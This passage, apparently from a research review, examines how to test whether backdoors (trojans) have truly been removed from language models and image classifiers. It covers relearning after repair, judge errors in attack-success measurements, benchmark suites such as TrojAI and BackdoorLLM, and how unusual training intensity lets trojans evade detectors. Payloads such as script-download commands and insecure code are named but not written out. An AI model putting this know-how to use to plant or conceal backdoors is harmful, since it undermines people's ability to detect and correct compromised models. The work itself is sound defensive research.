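They looked for the reason by mixing the weights of the trojaned model $\theta$ and the repaired model $\theta'$:

$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta + t\,\theta'.$$

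For most defences, the ASR rose above 20% once the trojaned model made up more than half of the mixture, but for the repair with the real trigger, it stayed at 2% or less until that share passed 80%. Most defences had therefore moved the model only to the first point where the ASR was low, which was still close to the trojaned model. Min and colleagues then designed a defence that pushes the model further from the trojaned one. Its average ASR after retraining was between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the dataset and model.

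This mixing test needs no training, and a tester always has both models. Min and colleagues left language models to future work, so it is unknown whether the test works as well on them.

They also reactivated trojans without changing any weights, by adding small disturbances to the triggered images. Their first version also fooled clean classifiers, so they penalised disturbances that worked on a model without the trojan. A strong enough search can make almost any model misbehave, and a tester with no clean model for comparison may mistake this for a surviving trojan.

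### Comparing the speed of relearning

Fu and Gao ran a similar test on language models. They used LoRA to plant a trojan in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a payload that was a command to download and run a script. After the repair, they trained each model on five poisoned examples and measured the ASR after every pass. The last column shows the loss on those examples during the first pass. A lower loss means the model gave the payload a higher probability.

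| Starting model | Before | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned, main direction erased | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Trojaned, six directions erased | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Never trojaned, no fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Never trojaned, fine-tuned on clean data | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.02 |

All four models look the same before retraining, and the first three look the same after two passes. A tester can distinguish the model with one direction erased from one that never had the trojan only by checking after exactly one pass. A tester who retrained the models for too long would conclude that every repair had failed.

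The head start seems to come from something specific that the repair left behind. When Fu and Gao scrambled the directions in the trojaned adapter but kept its size the same, the model relearned the trojan no faster than the original model did. The trojan returned in one pass when they instead added random noise to the trojaned adapter.

The repair might have left only part of the trojan. A model that remembers the payload's text would predict it easily even if the link from the trigger were gone. Retraining the model with the old payload and a new trigger would help show whether that link survived, because a model that remembers only the text should learn the new trigger as fast as it relearns the old one.

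The numbers in the table also come from only 12 test prompts, and zero payloads in 12 answers is compatible with a true rate as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Fu and Gao repeated some of the tests with 50 prompts and three training runs, and the model with six directions erased again scored 0% after one pass.

Fu and Gao ran the same test on other groups' methods, including NEEDLE, which still had an ASR of 58.3% before any retraining and 100% after one pass. This is only limited evidence against NEEDLE as published, because Fu and Gao applied a version that edits only the adapter and protects the adapter's main clean direction, whereas Kim and colleagues edit the full weights and protect the refusal directions.

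*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained repaired models that answer questions about images, using 10 to 500 poisoned samples. Models repaired by pruning, which deletes suspect parts of the network, regained a high attack success rate (ASR) with as few as 50 samples. The ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify. The paper infers that an attacker would have to rebuild the trojan from scratch, but it didn't compare the repaired models with one that had never been trojaned. OrthoPurify may well leave less of the trojan behind than pruning does, but without that comparison we can't tell whether it removes the trojan completely.

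Fast relearning matters more as evidence that part of the trojan remains than as a danger in itself, because an attacker who can train the repaired model could plant a new trojan. The more realistic worry is that a user fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose and accidentally reactivates the trojan. Retraining on harmless data tests for that more directly.

### Looking for the trigger's effect inside the model

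Hernandez calls a trojan "removed" if the payload no longer follows the trigger, and "erased" only if there is good reason to think the model no longer contains it. He aimed for erasure but settled for removal because he had no way to confirm erasure. One of his controls suggests a partial test. When he added random noise to the activations at certain points, the model sometimes produced the payloads for Charlie and Enter, the two trojans whose injection had seemed to fail. He later estimated that these payloads appeared in up to 1% of completions even without the noise, so more sampling might have found nearly everything the noise revealed.

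A trigger can also continue to affect a model that no longer produces the payload. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 115 experiments on displacing an unknown trojan with a known one, and concludes that recognising the trigger and carrying out the payload are separable in the agents' behaviour.

Comparing activations on triggered and plain prompts might expose such leftover recognition. Kim and colleagues did this for Gemma's refusal trojan, and after NEEDLE the two kinds of prompt were indistinguishable from layer 30 onwards. But they compared activations only along the trojan's estimated direction and the refusal directions, which are the ones NEEDLE erases or protects, so they would have missed a difference along any other direction.

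### How the injected payload shapes the measurement

Before removal, exact match worked almost perfectly on the trojan with the fixed apology. The injection data had taught the model one sentence, so there were no variants to miss, and the ASR was over 98% on both models. Variants appeared only after the removal attempt, so testers who check their scoring rule only on the trojaned model will not notice that exact match misses them. They also need to read a sample of answers from after the removal.

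Other payloads need different rules for deciding whether the trojan acted. Bouger and colleagues planted eight trojans. A simple program could recognise the ones that make the model switch to capitals or to German, but the one that makes it describe something positive is harder to recognise because plenty of ordinary text is positive. If the payload is a subtle bias, a single answer may not be enough to show that the trojan acted, so the tester has to compare how often the bias appears with and without the trigger. The same difficulty arises with insecure code, which models also write by mistake.

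Payloads like these need a judge, either a person or another model, and the judge's errors enter the ASR. Suppose the payload truly appears in a share $p$ of the answers. If the judge recognises it with probability $s$ and wrongly reports it in a share $f$ of the other answers, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a perfectly repaired model would still have a measured ASR of 5%, and a measured 14% would mean a true rate of about 11%. The accidental trigger rate is a good estimate of $f$ only if the judge is equally reliable on prompts with and without the trigger. It may not be after removal, when answers to triggered prompts can be garbled or oddly phrased in ways that are new to the judge.

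The payload affects relearning tests too. When Fu and Gao replaced the command with a paragraph of commercial phishing in Chinese, a model that had never been trojaned reached an ASR of 25% after one pass, compared with 0% when the payload was the command. A baseline measured with one payload therefore can't be used for another.

The injection route determines how easily a tester can get a baseline model that never had the trojan. If the trojan is in a LoRA adapter, the tester can use the model without the adapter. A trojan from pre-training requires a second model pre-trained on the same text without the poison. Hu and colleagues could provide one only because they had trained their models from scratch.

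## What do existing test suites vary, and what do they hold fixed?

Testers can build their own trojaned models, clean baselines and scoring rules, or take them from a test suite, which is a shared collection of such models or of code for making them. Suites make results easier to compare, but whatever a suite's builders hold fixed also stays fixed in every study that uses it.

Three suites show the pattern. TrojAI was a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) counts 19,264 models from it, about half of them with trojans. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) collects eight attacks and seven defences for language models. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has twelve attacks and reports more than 1,300 experiments.

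| Suite | Route | Training recipe | Trigger | Payload | Removal tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, large language models | A published model | Fine-tuning of an existing model | Words and short phrases | Fixed text, later an added advertisement | One round of 21 test models |
| BackdoorLLM | A published model; two attacks act only at run time | One LoRA recipe for five attacks, weight editing for one | Three strings, alone or combined, for the LoRA attacks | Wrong labels, slanted opinions, refusal, harmful compliance and others | The five LoRA attacks, with two payloads |
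| ELBA-Bench | A fine-tuned model (seven attacks); prompts or retrieved documents (five) | LoRA and similar low-cost methods | Words, phrases, sentences and optimised strings | Wrong labels, harmful answers, bad code, wrong reasoning | Nothing |

### Similar routes, similar training

The attacker in TrojAI and BackdoorLLM downloads a public model, plants a trojan and uploads the result for others to use. ELBA-Bench likewise gives its attacker control over fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues leave out poisoned pre-training data because they think attackers rarely have the access they would need. But work by Carlini and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues suggests that an attacker may need to control only a few hundred web pages, which seems to weaken that reason.

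TrojAI did vary the training in its earlier rounds. The evaluation team trained small image classifiers from scratch, starting each one from different random weights. The team did not have the resources to do this for large language models, so it made all of them by fine-tuning existing models, even those in the round named "llm-pretrain". The three language-model rounds had only 194 models, about 1% of the programme's total.

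Reese and colleagues observed that which detectors worked depended on whether a model was fine-tuned or trained from scratch. Models fine-tuned from the same source end up with weights close to that source, so a detector that analyses weights can subtract the source's weights and look for anything odd in the difference. Such detectors were therefore well suited to fine-tuned models, while detectors that search for the trigger did better on models trained from scratch.

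However, they also found that weight analysis was much less effective on large models than on small ones. The largest models in the programme were also fine-tuned, so the two effects oppose each other there, and the rounds were not designed to separate them.

BackdoorLLM includes four types of attack, but much of this added variety is of no use for testing removal. Two of its attacks act only at run time, so they leave nothing in the weights to remove. A third, the weight-editing attack BadEdit, hardly works on newer models. In one test, the trigger was meant to make the model label film reviews as negative. It raised the rate of that label from 59% to almost 100% on GPT-2, but only from 48% to 61% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

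That leaves five attacks that poison the training data. Li and colleagues planted all of them with LoRA, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. They varied the number of poisoned examples for the payload of complying with harmful requests. With a single-word trigger, going from 100 examples to 400 raised the ASR from 83% to 88%. But they measured only how well these trojans worked, not whether using more examples made them harder to remove.

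### Where the variety lies

The five poisoning attacks in BackdoorLLM differ mainly in their triggers, which are all built from the same three strings: a made-up word, a phrase about OpenAI and a phrase stating that the year is 2024. Three attacks use one string each, a fourth picks one of the three at random for each poisoned example, and the fifth puts all three into the same prompt. A removal method that passes all five tests has therefore been shown to work only on these short strings, used singly or together.

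Even so, these small differences affected how often the trojans worked. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the phrase giving the year produced a refusal 55% of the time, compared with 99% for the phrase about OpenAI. When the payload was a slanted opinion, the phrase giving the year produced it only 5% of the time. A low ASR after removal would then be little evidence that the removal worked, because the ASR was already low.

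TrojAI used many more text triggers, but they were all words or short phrases inserted into the text. Its image rounds included triggers that changed the whole picture, such as a sepia filter. Its text rounds had no equivalent, such as the Shakespearean style that defeated several defences in other studies.

The TrojAI team first taught models to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The models learned the phrase so well that, given only "mercury", they supplied the other two words. This made the trojans easy to find, much as memorised poisoned examples do in the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues. After this problem, the team used a Llama model to write poisoned answers that differed from the clean ones in content. In one example, the trojaned model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises an invented product. The model could write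 new advertisements to suit questions outside its training data. Such payloads are closer to the open-ended behaviour a real attacker might want, but they are harder to score.

ELBA-Bench covers the widest range of tasks and, unlike the other two suites, reports how often a trojan responds to a false trigger. Trojans with the same ASR can differ greatly on this measure. Two of its attacks made Llama-2-7B-Chat mislabel 100% of triggered Twitter posts, but when the posts contained a false trigger instead, the model mislabeled 99% under one attack and only 10.5% under the other. These trojans may also respond differently to removal. Iwahana and colleagues' dummy trigger partly activated the attacker's trojan before they had trained the model to respond to the dummy, so a trojan that responds to almost anything unusual could be easy for methods like theirs to remove. Nobody has tested this with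 ELBA-Bench.

The payload also affects how well an attack works. One ELBA-Bench attack made Llama-2-7B-Chat write the attacker's code in 96% of cases, but an attack of the same type made it comply with harmful requests in only 15%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the compliance rate was 80%. So it is hard to predict from an attack's name how strong the trojan will be in a particular model.

### How TrojAI scored removal

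TrojAI began as a detection programme and added removal in its second phase, from 2022. Teams submitted software, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on hidden models. This kept the teams from inspecting the test models by hand or fitting their methods to the triggers. NIST scored each repaired language model with a measure called fidelity:

$$F = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0} \times \frac{M_1}{M_0}.$$

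Here $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the ASR before and after the repair, and $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A perfect repair scores 1. The test set also includes models without trojans. For those, the first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on MMLU.

Reese and colleagues show the leaderboard for the language-model round as it stood in late 2024. The best of the seven entries had a fidelity of 0.52, which sounds like a job half done. It was probably much less. The averages on the leaderboard imply that twelve of the 21 models had trojans and nine did not. A method that changed nothing would score 1 on the nine clean models and 0 on the others, for an average of

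$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 12 \times 0}{21} \approx 0.43.$$

If the best entry did no damage to the clean models, its average on the trojaned ones was only about 0.16. Its ASR after removal was still 66%, compared with 76% for an entry named after the template code NIST gave the teams. Another entry cut the ASR to 40.5%, but its MMLU score was 25%, the same as random guessing on four-option questions.

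The results for image classifiers were far better. One team reached a fidelity of 0.97 with a small network that corrects the classifier's activations. They trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with trojans, from an earlier TrojAI round. The teams in the language-model round had only two models to learn from. That difference may explain the gap, but image classifiers may also be easier to repair.

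Methods that learn from known trojaned models can be limited by the suite those models come from. The same team built Tele-LoRA for language models, which uses a model's activations on ordinary sentences to predict a LoRA adapter that should suppress the trojan. The team sees it as an advantage that Tele-LoRA can be fitted to a particular type of attack. But if all the examples come from one injection method, the predictor may learn to suppress few trojans other than those injected that way.

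Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The methods in the programme could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. They also warn that attempting removal on a model that never had a trojan can reduce its ordinary accuracy without any benefit.

### Which defences BackdoorLLM tested

Li and colleagues tested their seven defences only on the five attacks that poison training data, with two payloads: refusal and compliance with harmful requests. They found no public defences for most of the other attack types. One of the seven defences uses GPT-4 to detect prompts that contain a trigger and does not repair the model. The table shows the average attack success rate of the five attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat with each of the other six defences.

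| Defence | Changes the weights? | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | Yes | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation | Yes | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | Yes | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the sampling temperature | No | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | No | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | Yes | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The 84.2% in the first row comes from the suite's main results. The paper's table of defences gives 96.1%, but all five figures behind that average match the results for a different payload (wrong sentiment labels), so they look like a copying error. The lower figure also fits the paper's remark that some defences made harmful compliance more frequent. The higher figure would make every defence appear to have helped, though five of the six made almost no difference.

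CROW looks like a nearly complete solution when the payload is refusal but does nothing useful when it is harmful compliance, even though the triggers and the LoRA recipe are the same. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal is easier to remove because the model always gives much the same answer, whereas harmful answers vary with the request. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which would make harmful compliance more likely. They did not test either explanation separately.

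Successful removal should also lower the two columns to different levels. The trojaned models almost never refused without a trigger, so the refusal rate should fall close to zero. But they complied with about 33% of harmful requests even without a trigger, and removing the trojan would not by itself change that. CleanGen's 42.2% is therefore better than it seems, since it closes roughly four fifths of the gap between triggered and plain prompts.

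However, neither CleanGen nor a change in temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, removes the trojan. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes and leaves the weights unchanged, so the trojan would still work if someone ran the model without CleanGen. For the refusal trojans, the best temperature was so high that the answers may well have been incoherent. The suite's measure of text quality would not show this, because its score was identical with and without the temperature change.

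The averages don't show how much the results differed between triggers. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the ASR of the refusal trojan from 99% to 11% when the trigger was the phrase about OpenAI, but only from 94.5% to 70% when it was the made-up word.

The same fine-tuning cut the ASR from 55% to 8.5% for the phrase giving the year. Similar fine-tuning had not weakened Kim and colleagues' refusal trojan on Gemma, which was also planted with LoRA and triggered by a phrase giving the year. The two trojans have the same kind of trigger, payload and injection, so a label such as "refusal trojan, planted with LoRA" fits both, but they differ in the base model, the training data and how firmly the trojan was implanted at the start.

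### What fixed training settings can hide

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo et al., 2024) tested whether the training recipe affects trojan detection. It kept the model, task and trigger the same and varied only how intensely the model was trained on the poisoned data.

TrojAI is one example of a suite with a narrow range of recipes. In one of its rounds, 420 text models had 197 different trigger phrases, but their learning rates were all within a factor of four. Suite builders choose settings like these to plant trojans reliably and quickly. An attacker, however, needs to train the model only once, can accept a trojan that works most of the time, and may care a great deal about avoiding detection.

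Yan and colleagues used the text classifier RoBERTa-base to judge film reviews and to recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each kind of trojan at three levels of intensity. Moderate training used the usual settings. Conservative training used less poisoned data and smaller steps, and stopped as soon as the trojan worked well enough. Aggressive training used larger steps and lasted much longer.

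They then tried three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger, while a meta classifier learns to recognise trojaned models from simple statistics of their weights, such as the average and largest value in each layer. On a standard set of TrojAI models, the detectors had caught 81%, 69% and 69% of the trojans.

Two tasks, three triggers and three detectors give 18 settings. Conservative and aggressive training each made the trojans harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, the meta classifier's success on the hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. The models' accuracy on clean text hardly changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the difference.

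The figure of 12 out of 18 may understate the effect, because PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained trojans on film reviews, and its results there could hardly get worse.

Conservative training evaded PICCOLO better, while aggressive training evaded DBS and the meta classifier better. A suite that added only one of these training intensities would still have favoured some detectors over others.

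The failures of the trigger-searching detectors have a fairly clear explanation. These detectors look for a string $t$ that makes the model give the attacker's label $y^*$ to ordinary inputs. They do this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log p(y^* \mid x \oplus t)\right],$$

where $x \oplus t$ is the input with $t$ attached, and the average is over inputs whose correct label is something else. The search follows the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ downhill, then treats a very low value as a sign of a trojan.

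Yan and colleagues mapped this loss around the real trigger for one set of models. At the trigger, the loss was about 0.6 after moderate training but about 5.0 after conservative training, because conservative training had stopped before the model fitted the poisoned examples closely. The loss still sloped down to the trigger, but a detector that reached it would probably not have recognised it. After aggressive training, the model responded so specifically to the exact trigger that the loss was almost flat in a wide area around it, and the search had no slope to follow.

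The meta classifier failed for another reason. It had learned from 100 models whose training settings came from TrojAI's usual narrow range. Aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, so their statistics looked unlike anything in that set. The group suggests adding models trained at other intensities but did not test whether this would fix the problem.

The study is limited as evidence about removal because it used one small classifier, its trojans only changed a label, and it tested whether detectors could find a trojan rather than whether a defender could remove one. Fine-tuning on clean data does not search for a trigger, so it will not necessarily fail in the same cases. The result is more relevant to removal methods that begin with a search, such as SANDE, which searches for a soft prompt. If aggressive training leaves that search without a useful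 gradient, the removal step would rely on a wrong search result.

Szablewski and colleagues varied the training technique on purpose in language models, but they too left removal untested.

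## How should a varied set of test attacks be built and scored?

A removal test can vary the injection, as Yan and colleagues did when testing detection. The tester has to decide which injections to include, how to combine them, and how to summarise results that may range from complete success to complete failure.

### The threat model and the factors

A threat model specifies what the attacker can see and change, and what the defender has available. The tester needs it first because it determines which injections belong in the test. If the attacker publishes the model, the test can include any stage, recipe or trigger the attacker has the resources to use. If the attacker only poisons web text, the tester should train a model on the poisoned text with a process that a developer might plausibly use, including the later instruction tuning.

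Test injections can easily depart from the threat model. Kim and colleagues assume an attacker who contributes poisoned examples but cannot see or change the clean ones and does not control the training. For the refusal trojan, however, they balanced the clean data themselves. They also added harmful requests that contained the trigger and received an ordinary safe refusal, so that the trojan would not distort their safety measurements. The attacker they describe could not count on such a well-balanced training set.

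In experimental design, a factor is something the tester changes on purpose, and its levels are the values it takes. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the dataset for the first TrojAI round, has three factors: the network's architecture (three levels), the size of the trigger (two levels) and the share of poisoned images (two levels). That makes 12 combinations, each with around 42 of the about 500 trojaned models in the training set.

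Each level of trigger size and poisoning is a range. A large trigger, for example, covers between about 16% and 24% of the traffic sign, with the exact size varying at random. NIST also recorded the trigger's colour and number of sides without controlling them.

A suite of language models could work the same way. The tester would control the stage, the update method (LoRA or full fine-tuning), the trigger and the payload. The learning rate, the number of poisoned examples and the number of passes would vary at random within wide ranges. This would avoid the narrow training settings that Yan and colleagues criticised, without adding any combinations.

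None of the three factors in that first round was strongly related to how well a detector did. A tidy design doesn't guarantee that its factors matter, so they should be chosen using earlier evidence. For removal, the evidence is strongest for the payload and the update method. It is weaker for the stage of training, but laboratory trojans differ most in this respect from the ones a poisoner could plant.

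### One change at a time, then several together

Suppose a tester chooses three stages (continued pre-training, SFT and preference training), two update methods, three triggers (a word, a phrase and a writing style) and three payloads (a fixed sentence, a refusal and insecure code). The approach that takes the least work is to pick one standard trojan and change one factor at a time, which requires 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 kinds of trojan. If a removal method works on the standard trojan but fails when only the update method changes, and repeated training runs give the same result, the update method is the likely cause.

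This approach reveals how each change affects the standard trojan, but the same change may affect another trojan differently. Statisticians call this an interaction. The tests of Obliviate in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* contain a large one. When the user trained with LoRA, the defence left an ASR of 10.3% for the POR attack on film reviews. Changing the attack to NeuBA raised this by 68.8 points, and changing the task to news topics raised it by 89.7. If the two effects simply added up, making both changes would give

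$$10.3 + 68.8 + 89.7 = 168.8\%,$$

which is impossible. The measured rate was 41.4%. Someone who had tried only the single changes would have expected the combination to be the hardest case, but it was the second easiest of the four.

Reese and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they studied which properties of a model made its trojan hard to detect. They first plotted average performance against one property at a time, but found that such plots often don't show interactions between properties. They eventually used decision trees, which split the models by several properties in turn.

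The way to find every interaction is to build every combination, which is called a full factorial design. In this example, it has

$$3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 54$$

cells, or kinds of trojan. Results can differ between training runs that use the same settings, so the tester needs several models per cell. Three random seeds make 162 models. Testing five removal methods on each, as many as Kim and colleagues compared, takes 810 removal runs, and trying each method at three strengths takes 2,430. A second base model would double all of these figures.

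A full design, which tests every combination of factors, soon becomes impractical as factors are added. The TrojAI rounds recorded an average of 50 properties, with an average of 107 possible values each, and Reese and colleagues found that full coverage was computationally infeasible in most rounds.

### Building a third of the combinations

A fractional design includes only some of the cells, chosen to keep the levels balanced. The table shows one for the example, with the payload in each cell.

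| Stage | Word trigger | Phrase trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Fixed sentence | Refusal | Insecure code |
| SFT | Refusal | Insecure code | Fixed sentence |
| Preference training | Insecure code | Fixed sentence | Refusal |

The tester plants each of these nine trojans once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. That makes 18 cells instead of 54. At three models per cell, the tester trains 54 models instead of 162. Among the nine trojans, each payload appears once with every stage and once with every trigger, so the tester can fairly compare the average results for the three payloads.

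The drawback of this saving is that the stage and the trigger together now determine the payload. Suppose insecure code is hard to remove. The tester has seen it only in pre-training with a style trigger, in SFT with a phrase, and in preference training with a word. From the 18 cells, the tester cannot tell whether the payload or those three pairings of stage and trigger made removal hard.

Engineers often accept this risk because interactions are small in many physical processes. The Obliviate figures suggest that they may not be small for trojans, so a fractional design is better for screening than for a final assessment. After screening, the tester could use the averages to predict the results for a few of the 36 omitted cells, then build those cells to check the predictions. If the predictions are badly wrong, the tester should build all the combinations of the factors involved.

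### Checking that each trojan took hold

Because of a software bug, six models in the first TrojAI round were labeled "poisoned" but contained no trigger. Four were in the training set and two were among the 100 test models. NIST lists them and warns against using them. In a removal test, such a model would be scored as fully repaired, whatever the method did to it.

Weak trojans cause a milder form of the same problem. TrojAI's fidelity score uses the proportional fall in ASR, so cutting a trojan's ASR from 5% to 1% scores the same as cutting it from 100% to 20%. The tester should set a minimum starting ASR and a maximum accidental trigger rate in advance. If the threat model includes further training by the developer, the tester should check both after that training, because the trojans Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training hardly showed until SFT.

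Failed injections are a normal part of building a suite. The TrojAI team had 28,235 leftover models, more than it used, that either missed the accuracy standard or were spares. But rejecting models changes what the test measures. If most pre-training trojans fail the check and nearly all LoRA trojans pass, the remaining pre-training trojans are unusually strong. Readers can account for this only if the tester reports how many models failed in each cell.

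### Untargeted training as the baseline

Many planted trojans are fragile, so a removal method deserves credit only for what it achieves beyond untargeted training. In tests by Kim and colleagues, clean SFT alone removed Gemma's insult trojan triggered by the year phrase, so NEEDLE's 0.5% on that trojan is no evidence that it works better than untargeted training. Clean SFT had no effect on the refusal trojan with the same trigger, so NEEDLE's 6.5% on that one is strong evidence that it does.

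The tester should also tune the baseline, giving it as many attempts as the new method gets, and compare the two at settings where they cause the same loss of ordinary ability. Kim and colleagues ran clean SFT with a single learning rate, although the learning rate can determine whether such training removes a trojan. Pirate training would be a useful second baseline.

### Holding out whole families of attack

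Most removal methods have settings, such as a learning rate or the layers to edit. If researchers choose these settings using the trojans they later report on, the results will be too favourable. Kim and colleagues rightly fixed the number of protected refusal directions before their later experiments. But they compared several of NEEDLE's other design choices on the insult trojan with the made-up word, and that trojan also counts towards the method's average.

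Machine-learning researchers usually deal with this by randomly splitting their examples into a set for tuning and a set for testing. TrojAI had three sets in most rounds: a public training set, a hidden test set, and a hidden holdout set that the organisers used to check for overfitting. Teams could submit an entry roughly every twelve hours, so they could have tuned their entries to the test set by trial and error. Reese and colleagues saw no sign of this in the round they examined. The entries often did better on the public models than on the hidden ones, but they did not do notably better on the test set than on the holdout set.

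However, the organisers found a different weakness when they tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's entries improved on both hidden sets of their own round but did not generalise well to the two earlier rounds. A random split would not have revealed this, because the models on both sides come from the same kind of injection. Although these detectors were for image classifiers, the same reasoning applies to removal.

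A better split keeps whole families apart, where a family is a group of trojans that share an injection method. Let $R_g(s)$ be the average ASR in family $g$ after removal with settings $s$, considering only settings that keep the loss of ordinary ability below an agreed limit. To test on family $f$, the researcher chooses

$$\hat{s}_{-f} = \arg\min_{s} \sum_{g \neq f} R_g(s)$$

and then reports $R_f(\hat{s}_{-f})$. In the example, they could tune the method on trojans from SFT and preference training, test it on those from continued pre-training, and then rotate the stages so that each serves once as the unseen one.

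Choosing which attacks to hold out means making an assumption about what might surprise the defender. Holding out a trigger word tests very little if every other trigger is also a word. In research on robustness to unforeseen attacks, researchers train image classifiers to withstand one kind of distortion and then test them on others, and the protection often carries over poorly. The removal method must also be designed without using the held-out kind of attack. For example, NEEDLE has a special procedure for refusal trojans, so a test that treats refusal as an unseen payload would have to run NEEDLE without that procedure.

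### What one average can hide

OSFT, which trains the model on prompts that contain the trigger, left the following ASRs on the six Gemma trojans:

$$0\%, \quad 0\%, \quad 0.5\%, \quad 0.5\%, \quad 84\%, \quad 91.5\%.$$

The first four, with the insult and refusal payloads, average 0.25%. If Kim and colleagues had tested only these, OSFT would have looked like a complete solution. The average over all six is 29.4%, which is far from every individual result, and the worst is 91.5%.

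The average also depends on how many trojans of each kind the suite contains. If code trojans make up a share $w$ of the suite, the expected average is about

$$0.25\,(1-w) + 87.75\,w,$$

because the two code trojans average 87.75%. That gives 9% if one trojan in ten is a code trojan and 44% if half of them are. Nothing about OSFT has changed between these two figures.

The next table compares the five methods on the same Gemma trojans. The last two columns give the average change in benchmark performance and in the rate of harmful responses.

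| Method | Mean ASR | Worst ASR | Trojans below 5% | Benchmarks | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 6.5% | 5 of 6 | −0.5% | +4.0 points |
| CROW | 5.0% | 24.5% | 5 of 6 | −14.8% | +19.8 points |
| OSFT | 29.4% | 91.5% | 4 of 6 | +0.7% | +6.0 points |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 96.5% | 1 of 6 | +1.6% | +6.5 points |
| Clean SFT | 69.3% | 100% | 1 of 6 | +0.8% | +1.4 points |

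Mean attack success rate (ASR) was fairly similar after OSFT and BD-VAX, but OSFT almost eliminated four trojans and BD-VAX only one. NEEDLE and CROW each reduced ASR below 5% for five trojans, but CROW did far more damage.

Averaging also hides side effects. The detailed results imply that OSFT's 6-point average change in harmful responses covers a range from −21 to almost +19 points. For the two code trojans, the rate of harmful responses rose by 12 to 13 points, so a defender would have had a less safe model that still contained its trojan. The tester should therefore report the side effects for each trojan beside its ASR.

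Which summary to put first depends on the threat model. An attacker who controls the injection can choose the kind of trojan the defence handles worst, so the worst case matters most. The mean is more suitable if the attacker cannot choose, as when a developer's own recipe determines how the poison enters the model, but the tester has to weight each recipe by how common it is. The spread is most useful to researchers, because a wide spread suggests that some property of the trojans determines whether the method works.

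The worst case, the highest of 54 measured rates, is partly due to chance, and it tends to rise as a suite grows even if the removal method stays the same. Testers should therefore average over seeds within each cell before looking for the worst cell, and compare worst cases only between methods tested on the same suite.

No summary of these six results can show how well OSFT works against trojans injected in a different way, because these six differ only in trigger and payload.

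### How much twenty successes can show

Suppose a method removes the trojan from all 20 models in a test. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the models are independent random draws, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%.$$

If a removal method succeeds on all 20 test models, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about one in seven. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 successes in a row, and bringing it below 1% takes 299.

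If none of 200 triggered prompts produces the payload, that model's true attack success rate (ASR) is probably below 1.5%. Testing more prompts would make this estimate more precise, but it would not show how well the removal method works on other trojans.

The limit can also be too optimistic, because models that share an injection method are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 20 models come from four injection families, and the removal method either works on a whole family or fails on all of it. The test then has only four independent results, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 53% on the share of families where removal fails. Adding more seeds within the four families would not lower that limit.

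The calculation also applies only to the population the models came from. Twenty successes on randomly chosen LoRA trojans are evidence about other LoRA trojans from the same process, but not direct evidence about trojans inserted during pre-training.

### Is simulated variety worth the cost?

Nobody knows how real attackers inject trojans, so a suite with 54 kinds may be no more realistic than a suite with one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their trojans leave out some problems a defender might meet, such as faults that arise without an attacker and trojans designed to evade methods that edit a model's internal directions. This uncertainty is a good reason not to present a suite's average as a real-world success rate. It matters less when results are reported for each family separately, because a defender worried about published LoRA adapters can look at the results for that family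 alone. A failure in any realistic family is also informative, even if nobody knows how common that family is.

Researchers may also fit their methods to any suite that becomes popular. In TrojAI, one team's early entries for an image round did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. A later entry did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, which suggests that the team had been overfitting. The organisers reduced the number of public models over time, partly to push teams towards more general methods. TrojAI's removal round for language models had no separate holdout set. A removal suite could publish the code for planting trojans but keep the test models secret, and replace them regularly with new families. This costs money, and outsiders cannot easily check secret models for errors.

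Cost is a harder problem for pre-training, and it kept even the TrojAI team from training its language models from scratch. A third of the cells in the full example involve pre-training, so a tester starting from scratch would have to pre-train 54 models. Anwar and colleagues ask whether some form of fine-tuning could stand in for pre-training in studies of poisoning. An obvious candidate is to continue pre-training from a public checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia.

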